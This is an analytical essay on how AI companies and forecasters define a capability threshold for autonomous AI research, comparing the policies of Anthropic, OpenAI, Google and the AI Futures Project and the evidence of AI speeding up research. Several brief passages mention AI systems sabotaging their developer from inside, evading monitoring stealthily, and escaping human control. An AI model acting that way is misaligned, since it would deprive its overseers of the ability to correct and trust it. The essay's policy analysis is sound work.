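# Defining Autonomous AI Research Capability as a Threshold

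## What a threshold for autonomous AI research is

A threshold for autonomous AI research is a written description of the point at which an AI system can do AI research without people, together with the response that should follow once a system reaches that point. AI companies include such descriptions in their safety policies, forecasters use them to define what they are predicting, and advocates of slowing AI development want to tie a pause to them. This work is called AI research and development, or AI R&D, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for people from the leading AI companies, government, academia and civil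 society.

Someone has to define what counts as autonomous AI research because it will probably not arrive on a single day. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, makes this point and adds that the automation of AI research has in some sense already begun. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says that by October 2026 several leading companies reported that AI wrote most of their new code, but no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. A threshold has to fall somewhere between these two levels of capability.

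### One experiment, from question to decision

At the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, research runs in a cycle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks the cycle into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them, design an experiment (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), run it, and analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. Toner and colleagues divide the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments from crashing and build datasets. The two jobs overlap in practice.

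Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment that went all the way round. It began with a question in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? People may one day have to train systems whose work they cannot fully check, and a weak model supervising a strong one is a way to rehearse that. Humans chose the question, and humans also settled how to score an answer. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method's score is then the share of the gap that it closes:

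$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% under weak supervision has recovered half the gap.

Once the question and the score are set, a researcher forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the strong model learns more when training skips the answers its supervisor was unsure about. The researcher writes the code, assembles the training data, starts the job, watches for failures, scores the result, and then keeps, changes or abandons the idea. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic also gave the problem to a group of agents running on Claude. (An agent is a model run in a loop, where it picks an action, such as executing a program, receives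 the output, and picks again.) The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. A lab in that position can drop the idea, rework it or pay for a larger trial. Choosing among these takes research judgement, often called research taste, which is a sense of which questions to pursue, which results to believe and when to stop. Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage there. The 97% also calls for some caution, because it is the company's own figure for one problem with a score fixed in advance, and it rests on a small comparison group of two people working for a week.

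### The feedback loop

AI research has its own capability threshold, unlike legal research, because it produces better AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

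A company's model would take over some of the tasks in the research cycle, so research would go faster and the next model would arrive sooner or be better. That model could then take over tasks the previous one couldn't do. After enough rounds, AI systems would run the entire cycle, and if nothing else held them back, capabilities would grow very quickly. Toner and colleagues give two reasons to worry about even milder forms of this process. People would see and understand less of how new systems are developed, and they would have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous capability. Their report also raises the possibility that most of the acceleration could happen inside a company, out of public view, until its effects were suddenly large.

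Experts disagree about whether the loop would keep accelerating, and the workshop report groups their views into rough models. In the explosion model, a productivity boost of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, because faster research also solves whatever was hard to automate. In the "fizzle" model, AI keeps taking over more of the work, but the research yields too little for its inputs to sustain compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early. In the "expanding pie" model, human researchers repeatedly find that progress now requires some new contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people stay central to progress, though it might still be very fast.

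The remaining model rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the whole would go only five times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. At 95%, it would go at most twenty times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can also do the last few per cent. People who expect an explosion think it will, while those who expect a plateau think the tasks AI has taken over so far are systematically easier to specify and check than the rest.

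Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle this disagreement before anyone has to write a threshold, since each camp can fit unfavorable evidence into its own view. For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One observer takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while another blames clumsy software tools and expects a sudden jump once they improve. Similarly, if no serious bottleneck has appeared, either none exists or it has not yet started to slow progress. The participants did broadly agree that explosion scenarios are possible and deserve preparation now. A usable threshold therefore has to make sense to people with opposite views about where the loop leads.

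### Description, test and consequence

A capability threshold consists of a description of what a model can do, a way to test whether a given model fits that description, and a consequence if it does.

OpenAI supplied an example in November 2026. Its safety policy tracks a risk category called AI Self-Improvement, which includes a level called High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two new models, covers the evaluations behind the High verdict and the safeguards in separate chapters. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level, the first model it had released externally to do so, and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The release went ahead with precautions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes the consequence of the verdict: OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security. However, it applied those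 safeguards to both models, and both had also crossed its most severe level for cybersecurity, so it is hard to say how much the self-improvement verdict changed by itself.

A pause would be a much more severe consequence, and Anthropic notes that a credible one needs terms for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. When a threshold is part of a company's own policy, the company usually writes the description, runs the test and bears the consequence, so it has a reason to judge that a borderline result falls below the threshold.

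A model's test results depend partly on the test setup, as in the mouse-and-keyboard example. Testers run the model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, keeps its notes and feeds results back to it. A model that fails in a poor scaffold may succeed in a good one. Getting a model's best performance in a test, through better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or more computing time, is called elicitation. When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits. A threshold that refers only to "the model" doesn't specify which scaffold or how much elicitation to assume.

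### Capability, use and pace

The description can cover what a model could do if put to work, what people at a company actually hand over to AI, or how the speed of AI progress changes. Chan and colleagues propose measurements that separate these, because good scores on capability tests do not translate directly into productivity in real workplaces, and existing data provides little evidence about the consequences of automation.

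An AI model's capability, its use and the pace of research can vary separately. Suppose a company has a model that could carry a research project from question to checked result, but the security team forbids anyone to connect it to the company's code. The model has the capability, but nobody uses it, and research continues at its old pace. Now suppose that a rival's model cannot finish any project alone, but every researcher there uses it all day and gets twice as much done. The rival's pace of research may well have doubled, even though its model cannot do research autonomously.

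In 2026 Anthropic relied heavily on AI in its research, but people still directed the work. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer that spring merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation of the company's internal research. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, so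 personal output is evidently a different measure from company-wide progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that in METR's view AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold thus depended on how the threshold was defined. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that the company had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The same findings would not have met a threshold that required a fully autonomous researcher. In May, METR (2026) had objected that an Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

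The November estimate is not firm, however. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, in the same month it planned to sell shares to the public. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap.

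Capability tests can give early warning, since a model can usually do a task before people have reorganised their work around it. Records of use describe real research instead of test conditions, but they lag, and companies keep most of them private. The pace of progress is closest to what people fear from the loop, but it is the hardest to attribute to AI assistance, because more computing power or a lucky idea can also speed up progress. It also can't give advance warning, since the change has already happened by the time anyone has measured it.

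### The blanks in every definition

Whether the Claude agents in the supervision experiment did autonomous AI research depends on how we define that phrase.

One choice in defining the threshold is whose work to compare the AI's with. The agents easily beat two researchers working for a week, but did not show that they could replace the person who chose the research question, or a whole department over a year. Existing definitions range from an entry-level employee to a company's entire research staff. Systems could reach those levels years apart, or within months of each other if the explosion model is right.

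The threshold also depends on which tasks count as AI R&D. Toner and colleagues include data collection, new algorithms, and the design and manufacture of better hardware. Under this definition, a system that invented excellent training methods but could not help make chips would fall short of full automation. If only coding counts, some companies are most of the way to full automation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates autonomy task by task instead of choosing a single definition.

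A definition also has to state how much human help it allows. People chose the agents' problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment after that. The agents qualify as autonomous if the definition covers only the work done after the goal is set, but not if it includes finding the goal. Help during the run also matters, because a person who corrects an agent twice a day, or only approves its requests for computing power, may contribute almost nothing or may be the only reason the project succeeds.

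Reliability is easy to leave out of a definition, because a demonstration needs to work only once. But a definition without a success rate does not distinguish a system that finishes one project in twenty from one that hardly ever fails. Time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, include a success rate for this reason. Even a fairly high success rate per task can leave a long project likely to fail. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each dependent on the last, and nobody repaired the failures, the chance of completing all ten would be about 6%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the true figure could be much higher.

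Finally, the definition should account for cost. At $18,000 for 800 hours, the agents' computing cost $22.50 an hour, far less than a researcher at a frontier company earns. Other kinds of AI research need large training runs, where computing power is the main expense whoever designs the experiment. A definition that ignored cost would include a system that matched a good researcher at a hundred times the price, but a company would gain little from running thousands of copies of it, so the feedback loop would be weak. If the price then fell by a factor of a hundred, the loop could become strong even though the system's capabilities hadn't changed.

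## Definitions that compare the AI with a human job

A replacement test sets the threshold at the point where an AI system could do the whole job of a named kind of worker, such as a newly hired researcher. The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, contained such a test. OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also name milestones after human jobs, but a milestone named after a job isn't necessarily a replacement test. OpenAI's "research intern", for example, is a system that works under people and need not replace any of them.

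### Anthropic's junior researcher

Anthropic's first policy (Anthropic, 2023), published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. It mentioned autonomous AI research only among some early guesses about the fourth level, without referring to a human worker. A model would qualify if its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on who steals it. A model that codes well would enormously help a group with good ideas and few programmers but might add little for a group of excellent programmers.

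Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, introduced a comparison with a junior researcher. Under this version, a model crossed the AI R&D threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model also crossed it if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Anthropic put a number on the acceleration. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods, so a model trained with an algorithm twice as efficient counts as having had twice the computing. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the effective compute of frontier models grew each year by a factor of

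$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

The factors represent more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and improvements made after the main training run. "Dramatic acceleration" meant two such years of progress in one year, a factor of 35² ≈ 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The last factor was an informal estimate. If it were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would drop to about 550, so even the numerical part of the definition was fairly imprecise.

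The junior researcher definition included no numerical threshold. An appendix said Anthropic would assess this ability "by performance on representative tasks", but listed none. Anthropic could also declare a model below the threshold if the model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If the model could do them, Anthropic had to start testing whether it had reached the threshold.

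Version 2.0 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In principle, a vague definition should then lead to more caution, because it is hard to show that a model is far below a threshold nobody can locate. But Anthropic itself decided whether it had shown this, and a footnote left the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy to resolve any unintended ambiguity.

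Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 31 March 2025, split the threshold in two. Doing the work of a junior researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatically accelerating research became AI R&D-5, which requires stricter security. This was an improvement, because under the old wording a model that could stand in for one new hire crossed the same threshold as a model that doubled the pace of the whole field. The new appendix also omits the phrase about representative tasks, a change not listed in the changelog. The omission matters because a good score on a fair sample of tasks would have met the old definition, whereas under the new one it is only evidence that the model can do the work as a whole.

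Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May, kept the wording of both levels, but its changelog shows that the company's main concern had shifted since 2023. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic now thought the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, and that theft of the weights generally mattered little. A test of whether the AI can do the entire job doesn't suit this concern well, because a model that does 60% of a junior researcher's work, with a junior researcher's access to the code and the training jobs, has most of the same opportunities for sabotage as a model that does all of it.

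### What the clause includes and excludes

Anthropic's glossary explains terms such as "effective compute" but not "fully automate", "entry-level" or "remote-only", so a reader has to rely on their ordinary meanings.

"Fully automate" excludes assistance, however good. If a model writes all of a junior researcher's code but a person still has to decide whether the results make sense, the model has automated most of the job but remains below the threshold. The phrase presumably allows supervision. A human junior has a manager who sets goals and reviews the work, so an AI that got the same amount of direction ought to qualify. But the clause doesn't specify how much direction that is, and one new hire might get a meeting a week while another gets an hour a day. The clause also doesn't specify a success rate. Human juniors sometimes fail, so it seems fair to hold the AI to their failure rate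 rather than to perfection, but that too is a guess about what Anthropic meant.

"Entry-level" leaves out most of what senior researchers do, such as setting a research agenda, dividing computing power between teams, and deciding whether a surprising result justifies a large training run. The bar may still be high because the clause also says "at Anthropic", and a company that can choose among many strong applicants may well hire juniors who would count as senior elsewhere. Those words also tie the definition to employees whom outsiders cannot observe at work, and to a hiring standard that the company can change at any time.

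"Remote-only" excludes tasks that need a body, such as swapping a faulty server. The qualifier is sensible, since otherwise an AI could design its own successor and still fall short because it has no hands. The definition still includes everything done through a computer, which is nearly all of a researcher's job and involves much more than coding. A remote junior employee also joins video calls, asks a colleague why a dataset looks odd, argues about a plan in a shared document and admits to having broken something, none of which a coding benchmark covers.

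### OpenAI's assistant for every researcher

OpenAI began with tasks and only later brought in a worker. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded "model autonomy" at four levels:

- At Low, a model could take single actions on explicit instruction.
- At Medium, it could chain actions together and acquire resources, for example by completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr, or it could do well-specified coding on a toy codebase.
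- At High, it could do "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" (ML is machine learning) that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a proposed change to its own code that would train a new model to be better at editing code.
- At Critical, it could survive and replicate outside the company, steal its own weights, or conduct AI research "fully autonomously", for instance by finding and validating a way to double the efficiency of computing.

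These levels describe in detail what the model does, without comparing it to a human worker. They also combine two dangers, though a model that escapes might be quite different from one that speeds up research. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separated them. It made self-improvement its own category because OpenAI thought that a rapid acceleration in capabilities would be hard to track and possibly irreversible. It moved survival and replication to a list of risks for further study.

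To reach the new High level, a model's impact must be "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

This is a measure of help, and a model could reach it without replacing anybody. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week on code and an assistant takes over all of it. By Amdahl's law, the researcher's output could rise to 2.5 times its old level. If briefing the assistant and checking its work takes 10% of the week, output would only double. That is still a large effect, but the researcher still thinks of every experiment and judges the results. A model could provide this much help and still be unable to finish a project alone. Conversely, a model that could replace a junior researcher but was too slow or expensive to use would have almost no impact.

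Since only the impact counts, the model need not work like an engineer. A lot of fast, mediocre help might bring the same benefit as one good colleague. It is less clear how to add up the benefit across researchers. If the top tenth each got as much help as ten engineers would give and the rest got none, the average would still be one engineer per researcher, but OpenAI wrote "every", which suggests that the average isn't enough. Uneven use is a realistic worry. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

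The 2024 baseline is the best part of the definition because it is fixed. If OpenAI compared each new model with the previous one, every step might look small, and the steps could add up to a large gain without the company registering it. The drawback is that nobody at OpenAI still works as people did in 2024, so the company has to reconstruct the baseline from records and staff surveys.

AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes other parts of the document but accepts that the High level for self-improvement is not set too high, on the grounds that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under version 2, were below that level.

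### Interns and coders

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal it set the previous autumn, to build an automated research intern. OpenAI defined this as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company judged this by its own metrics. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be able to set its own research questions and need less supervision.

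The definition combines the supervision an intern would need with tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, in which time an intern would get far less done. Limiting the tasks to "well-defined" ones removes much of the difficulty, because someone has already decided what to find out and what an answer would look like. Like Anthropic's clause, the definition specifies no success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in. OpenAI acknowledged that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced.

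The word "autonomous" was also added and later dropped. According to a published summary of Heaven's (2026) article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the target in March 2026 was an "autonomous AI research intern". That description and the September definition could both fit a system that takes direction at the start and then works alone, but readers in March would probably have expected more independence than the September definition requires.

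OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours on a problem that a person could have solved in one hour adds a full workday to the total.

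The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone that is an actual replacement test. Its automated coder is an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. This requires much more engineering skill than Anthropic's clause, since the best engineers at a frontier company can do things that a new hire can't, but it is less demanding in that the system need not have ideas, choose between them or interpret results. *AI 2027* used an earlier variant, the superhuman coder, which had to match the best human coder on AI research tasks while also working faster and costing little enough to run in many copies. The companies' definitions rarely include speed or cost.

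### Where the comparison with a job breaks down

A job combines tasks that one person can do. Someone who can write a training script can usually also read a graph, remember last week's meeting and sense when a result is too good to be true, so an employer who hires for the first skill gets the others too. A model's skills don't go together in the same way. It may write code better than any engineer at the company and still miss something a student would catch. Anthropic's clause applies a single test to the whole job, so the model's worst skill determines whether it passes. A model may therefore change how research is done long before it passes the test.

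The tasks that make up a job also change once AI arrives. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. For example, a junior researcher in 2024 might have spent 30 hours a week on code and ten on checking results. If agents write the code by 2026, the junior might spend five hours directing them and 35 hours on checks, plans and explanations. A model that can do all the coding would then have automated three quarters of the 2024 job but at most an eighth of the 2026 job. If "entry-level Researcher" means whatever juniors do at the time of the test, the threshold gets harder to reach as AI improves, because any task that AI takes over soon stops being part of the job. Anthropic gave no year for its junior researcher, whereas OpenAI avoided this problem by giving one for its assistant.

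Juniors also differ from other workers in that companies hire them partly for the senior researchers they may become. In the first few months, a new graduate may take up more of other people's time than he or she saves, so the bar could be very low if only output counts. It is much higher if the job includes learning from a mentor and needing less help each quarter, because the AI would have to carry lessons from one project to the next and improve without a new round of training. Anthropic's phrase "the work of" suggests that only output counts, but a manager asked whether an AI could replace last year's hires would probably consider growth as well.

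A company can also copy a model, which it can't do with an employee. When Anthropic fills an entry-level position, it gains one researcher, but a model that could do the job would give it as many as its computers could run. The copies would still need direction. If one senior researcher can guide ten juniors, a thousand copies would need a hundred senior researchers, and the company would soon run short. Even with this limit, reaching the threshold would matter more than the term "entry-level" suggests.

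The number of copies depends on the price. At OpenAI, $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days, comparable to an engineer's salary, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. These are customer prices, which may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI. They also aren't the price of a replacement, because the people using the agents were still working alongside them. But they show that an AI "as good as a junior researcher" could cost about as much as an engineer or more than ten times as much.

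### One uneven model under every definition

A model could be superb at code but poor at noticing flawed experiments. Given an idea for a better training method, it could write a clean implementation in minutes, run 100 variants overnight and have a neat report ready by morning. But it might miss, for example, that some test questions had slipped into the training data, and that a variant scored well because it had been trained on the answers.

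Suppose that ten of the 100 variants are real improvements, and another 20 only look like improvements because of a hidden flaw. The report lists 30 successes, two thirds of them false. If a competent researcher spends a day checking them, the lab ends up with ten real improvements in two days, which might otherwise have taken months. If nobody checks, the lab builds its next model mostly on mistakes. The model is therefore extremely useful with a researcher checking its results but harmful without one, so it meets some of the definitions and not others.

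| Definition | Has the model crossed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: boost to a malicious programme | Probably | Thieves with competent researchers could catch the flaws themselves |
| Anthropic, October 2024: junior researcher or dramatic acceleration | Unclear | It depends on how many of the "representative tasks" contain a flaw, and on how much progress speeds up |
| Anthropic, 2025: AI R&D-4 | No | Juniors have to notice when a result is wrong |
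| OpenAI, 2023: High autonomy | Probably | The model can do novel machine learning tasks in real code |
| OpenAI, 2023: Critical, by way of research | No | The model cannot validate what it finds |
| OpenAI, 2025: High self-improvement | Probably | Researchers do the checking and still save a great deal of time |
| OpenAI, 2026: research intern | Yes | People define the task and judge the result |
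| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Probably | Noticing a flawed experiment may not count as coding |

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 and OpenAI's High level differ the most, although both refer to an ordinary research employee. OpenAI's definition includes a human researcher who can make up for what the model lacks, while Anthropic's does not. A model that relies on such help would therefore cross OpenAI's threshold early and might not cross Anthropic's for years.

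The October 2024 row shows how much a result can depend on who chooses the tasks. If Anthropic had drawn its representative tasks from finished projects, the model would have done very well, because people had already found and fixed the flaws, which is the part of the work it is bad at. A fairer sample would have included some experiments that were broken from the start, with no hint that anything was wrong.

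Whether the model qualifies as an automated coder depends on which tasks count as coding. Finding test questions in the training data is arguably debugging the data pipeline, which is a research engineer's job. If so, the company could not dismiss its coding staff, and the model does not qualify.

### Why a familiar worker may still beat a score

The obvious alternative is to fix a benchmark and a score, such as 80% on a set of research tasks. This would be far easier to check, but it is not clear what anyone would learn from it. A company's board couldn't tell from the score what it can safely hand over, or what goes wrong in the other 20%. A manager who has trained a dozen new researchers knows in detail what they can do, including skills that no one would think to test, and she can use all of that knowledge when asked whether she would give next month's project to the model or to a new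 hire. She would probably find the uneven model's weakness within a week or two, as soon as she had acted on a false result.

A definition based on a job also lasts longer than one based on tests, because it doesn't need amending when a benchmark becomes outdated. When Anthropic introduced its "entry-level researcher" threshold in 2024, it stopped using prespecified evaluations to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, because such tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and its most accurate ones changed frequently. According to a review of the policy's first year, still in the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026), staff had already replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in the 2023 policy with better ones, although the policy arguably required an amendment first.

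The defence works best when the model is far from the threshold. In 2024, managers would have agreed that no model was close to replacing a new hire. Near the threshold they would start to disagree, and outsiders could not settle the matter, because they can run a benchmark but can hardly judge how much a mid-career engineer adds at OpenAI without spending time there. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the safety document for GPT-5.5.

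In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a separate report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold. It would have helped somewhat if the definition had specified a year, a list of duties that included spotting broken experiments, how much of a manager's time the AI could use, and a price. But each addition would have turned the junior researcher from a person managers know into something closer to a benchmark.

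OpenAI and Anthropic were both still revising their policies in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. Anthropic had replaced version 2.2 of its policy in late February with version 3.0, whose AI R&D threshold concerns the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic declared that threshold met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reported that the company was also considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

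## Definitions that ask for whole projects or faster progress

A company can define a threshold without referring to any single worker, by specifying how much research an AI system must be able to do, such as a whole project or everything a team produces. It can also specify how fast AI has to improve, regardless of who does the work. By 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used both approaches. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, a model or company that meets either condition crosses the threshold.

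### A project, a team or a successor

By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that sets its own research questions. The research intern it announced in September 2026 works on questions that people have already defined, so the main new ability would be choosing the question. An AI that did this well could carry a project from question to checked result without a person doing any of the steps. But OpenAI spoke only of reducing supervision, and a company runs many projects at once. Someone still has to divide the computing power among them, decide which promising results belong in the next model, and find out whether those results work together. An AI that could run each project alone might still be bad at these tasks.

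OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, also covers whole projects. A model at its top tier for loss of control outperforms the best human experts "in executing most complex projects" and can work autonomously for long periods. "Executing" suggests that a person may still choose the project. The model must also be stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect it evading human control. The tier is a poor definition of autonomous research alone, because it would exclude a highly capable research system that was easy to monitor.

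Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires more than completing a project. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any team" could mean every team or at least one. A model that could replace 39 of 40 such teams would fall below the level on the first reading and be well past it on the second. Google probably means every team, because a model that could replace only the easiest team would hardly justify the exceptional security Google recommends at this level, or its warning that such a model could help someone with enough computing power reach much more powerful capabilities quickly.

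Even on the stricter reading, the level leaves a lot of work to people, including safety work, product work, and management decisions about which teams exist and what each should try to achieve.

The cost condition matters because experiments can cost more than researchers. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year in pay and uses $40 million of computing for its experiments. An AI that costs $15 million to run and needs the same experiments brings the total to $55 million, roughly comparable to the original $50 million. If the AI has worse judgement and needs twice as many experiments to get the same results, the total is $95 million, and Google could reasonably say that the model falls short. Counting "all-inclusive" costs can therefore reveal some poor judgement that a comparison with salaries would miss. Anthropic's current policy is more lenient about price and counts an AI as a substitute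 for human researchers if the cost is within a factor of five, so the wasteful system would qualify.

*When AI builds itself* gives the broadest of these definitions. In it, Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This covers every stage of the research cycle and also the choice of projects, which a single-project definition leaves to people. If this happened, Anthropic expects that people would mostly oversee, validate and verify a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. On present evidence, it thinks a milder future is more likely, in which people still set research directions and judge results.

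The boundary between these two futures is unclear. A person who validates the finished successor, finds a problem and sends it back has changed what the AI does next. Most people would probably still call the development autonomous if this happens once per model, but a person who does it every day is doing part of the research. Anthropic also doesn't define "successor". A model that improves its own training data overnight and retrains itself has produced a new model, but this is a much smaller achievement than designing a new generation from scratch.

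Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Intervention and understanding are separate conditions. If researchers approve every step of a training plan that none of them can understand, they have intervened often, but the AI has effectively designed the model. UA.News reported that Anthropic told prospective investors it did not expect to be able to safely remove human oversight or understanding. That is a judgement about whether Claude should be allowed to build its successors without them, and it could remain true after Claude becomes able to do so.

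### Why companies added pace

OpenAI's 2023 framework described its Critical level as an AI that does research fully autonomously. The 2025 version kept this idea and added an alternative based on speed. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". At this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for Critical models.

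OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. Testers can miss the agent, for instance by running the model in a poor scaffold, but a speedup is harder to overlook. A more basic reason to include speed is OpenAI's stated worry that, at this level, new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI, would appear faster than its oversight practices could handle. That could happen even with people still in charge of the research.

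Google has a separate acceleration level, which a model reaches when its use has led AI progress to accelerate substantially from historical rates, so a model that nobody uses can't reach it, however capable it is. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models integrated with workflows than from a single model. A test of one model's independence would miss this kind of acceleration, because no single component needs to be able to run a project. Google also recommends somewhat lighter security for this level than for its automation level, because someone who stole only the weights would not get the whole system.

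### A fifth of the time

If a model generation took five months in 2024, or about 152 days, a fifth of that would be 30 days. At that pace, a company would go through 12 generations a year instead of 2.4. OpenAI's example is "just 4 weeks", which implies an original generation of 20 weeks.

Because the faster pace must last for several months, OpenAI would make a great deal of progress before it has to act. After three months at that pace, the company would have made 15 months' worth of 2024 progress, and after six months, two and a half years' worth. The online critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this is too late and that OpenAI defined neither "generational improvement" nor "several months".

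OpenAI's example shows how much the missing definitions matter. The company previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it the following April. The wait was about 14 weeks if it ended with the announcement and 31 weeks if it ended with the release, so a fifth of it is either just under three weeks or just over six. If a new generation appeared every month, OpenAI would have crossed the threshold based on the release date but would still be some way short of it based on the announcement date.

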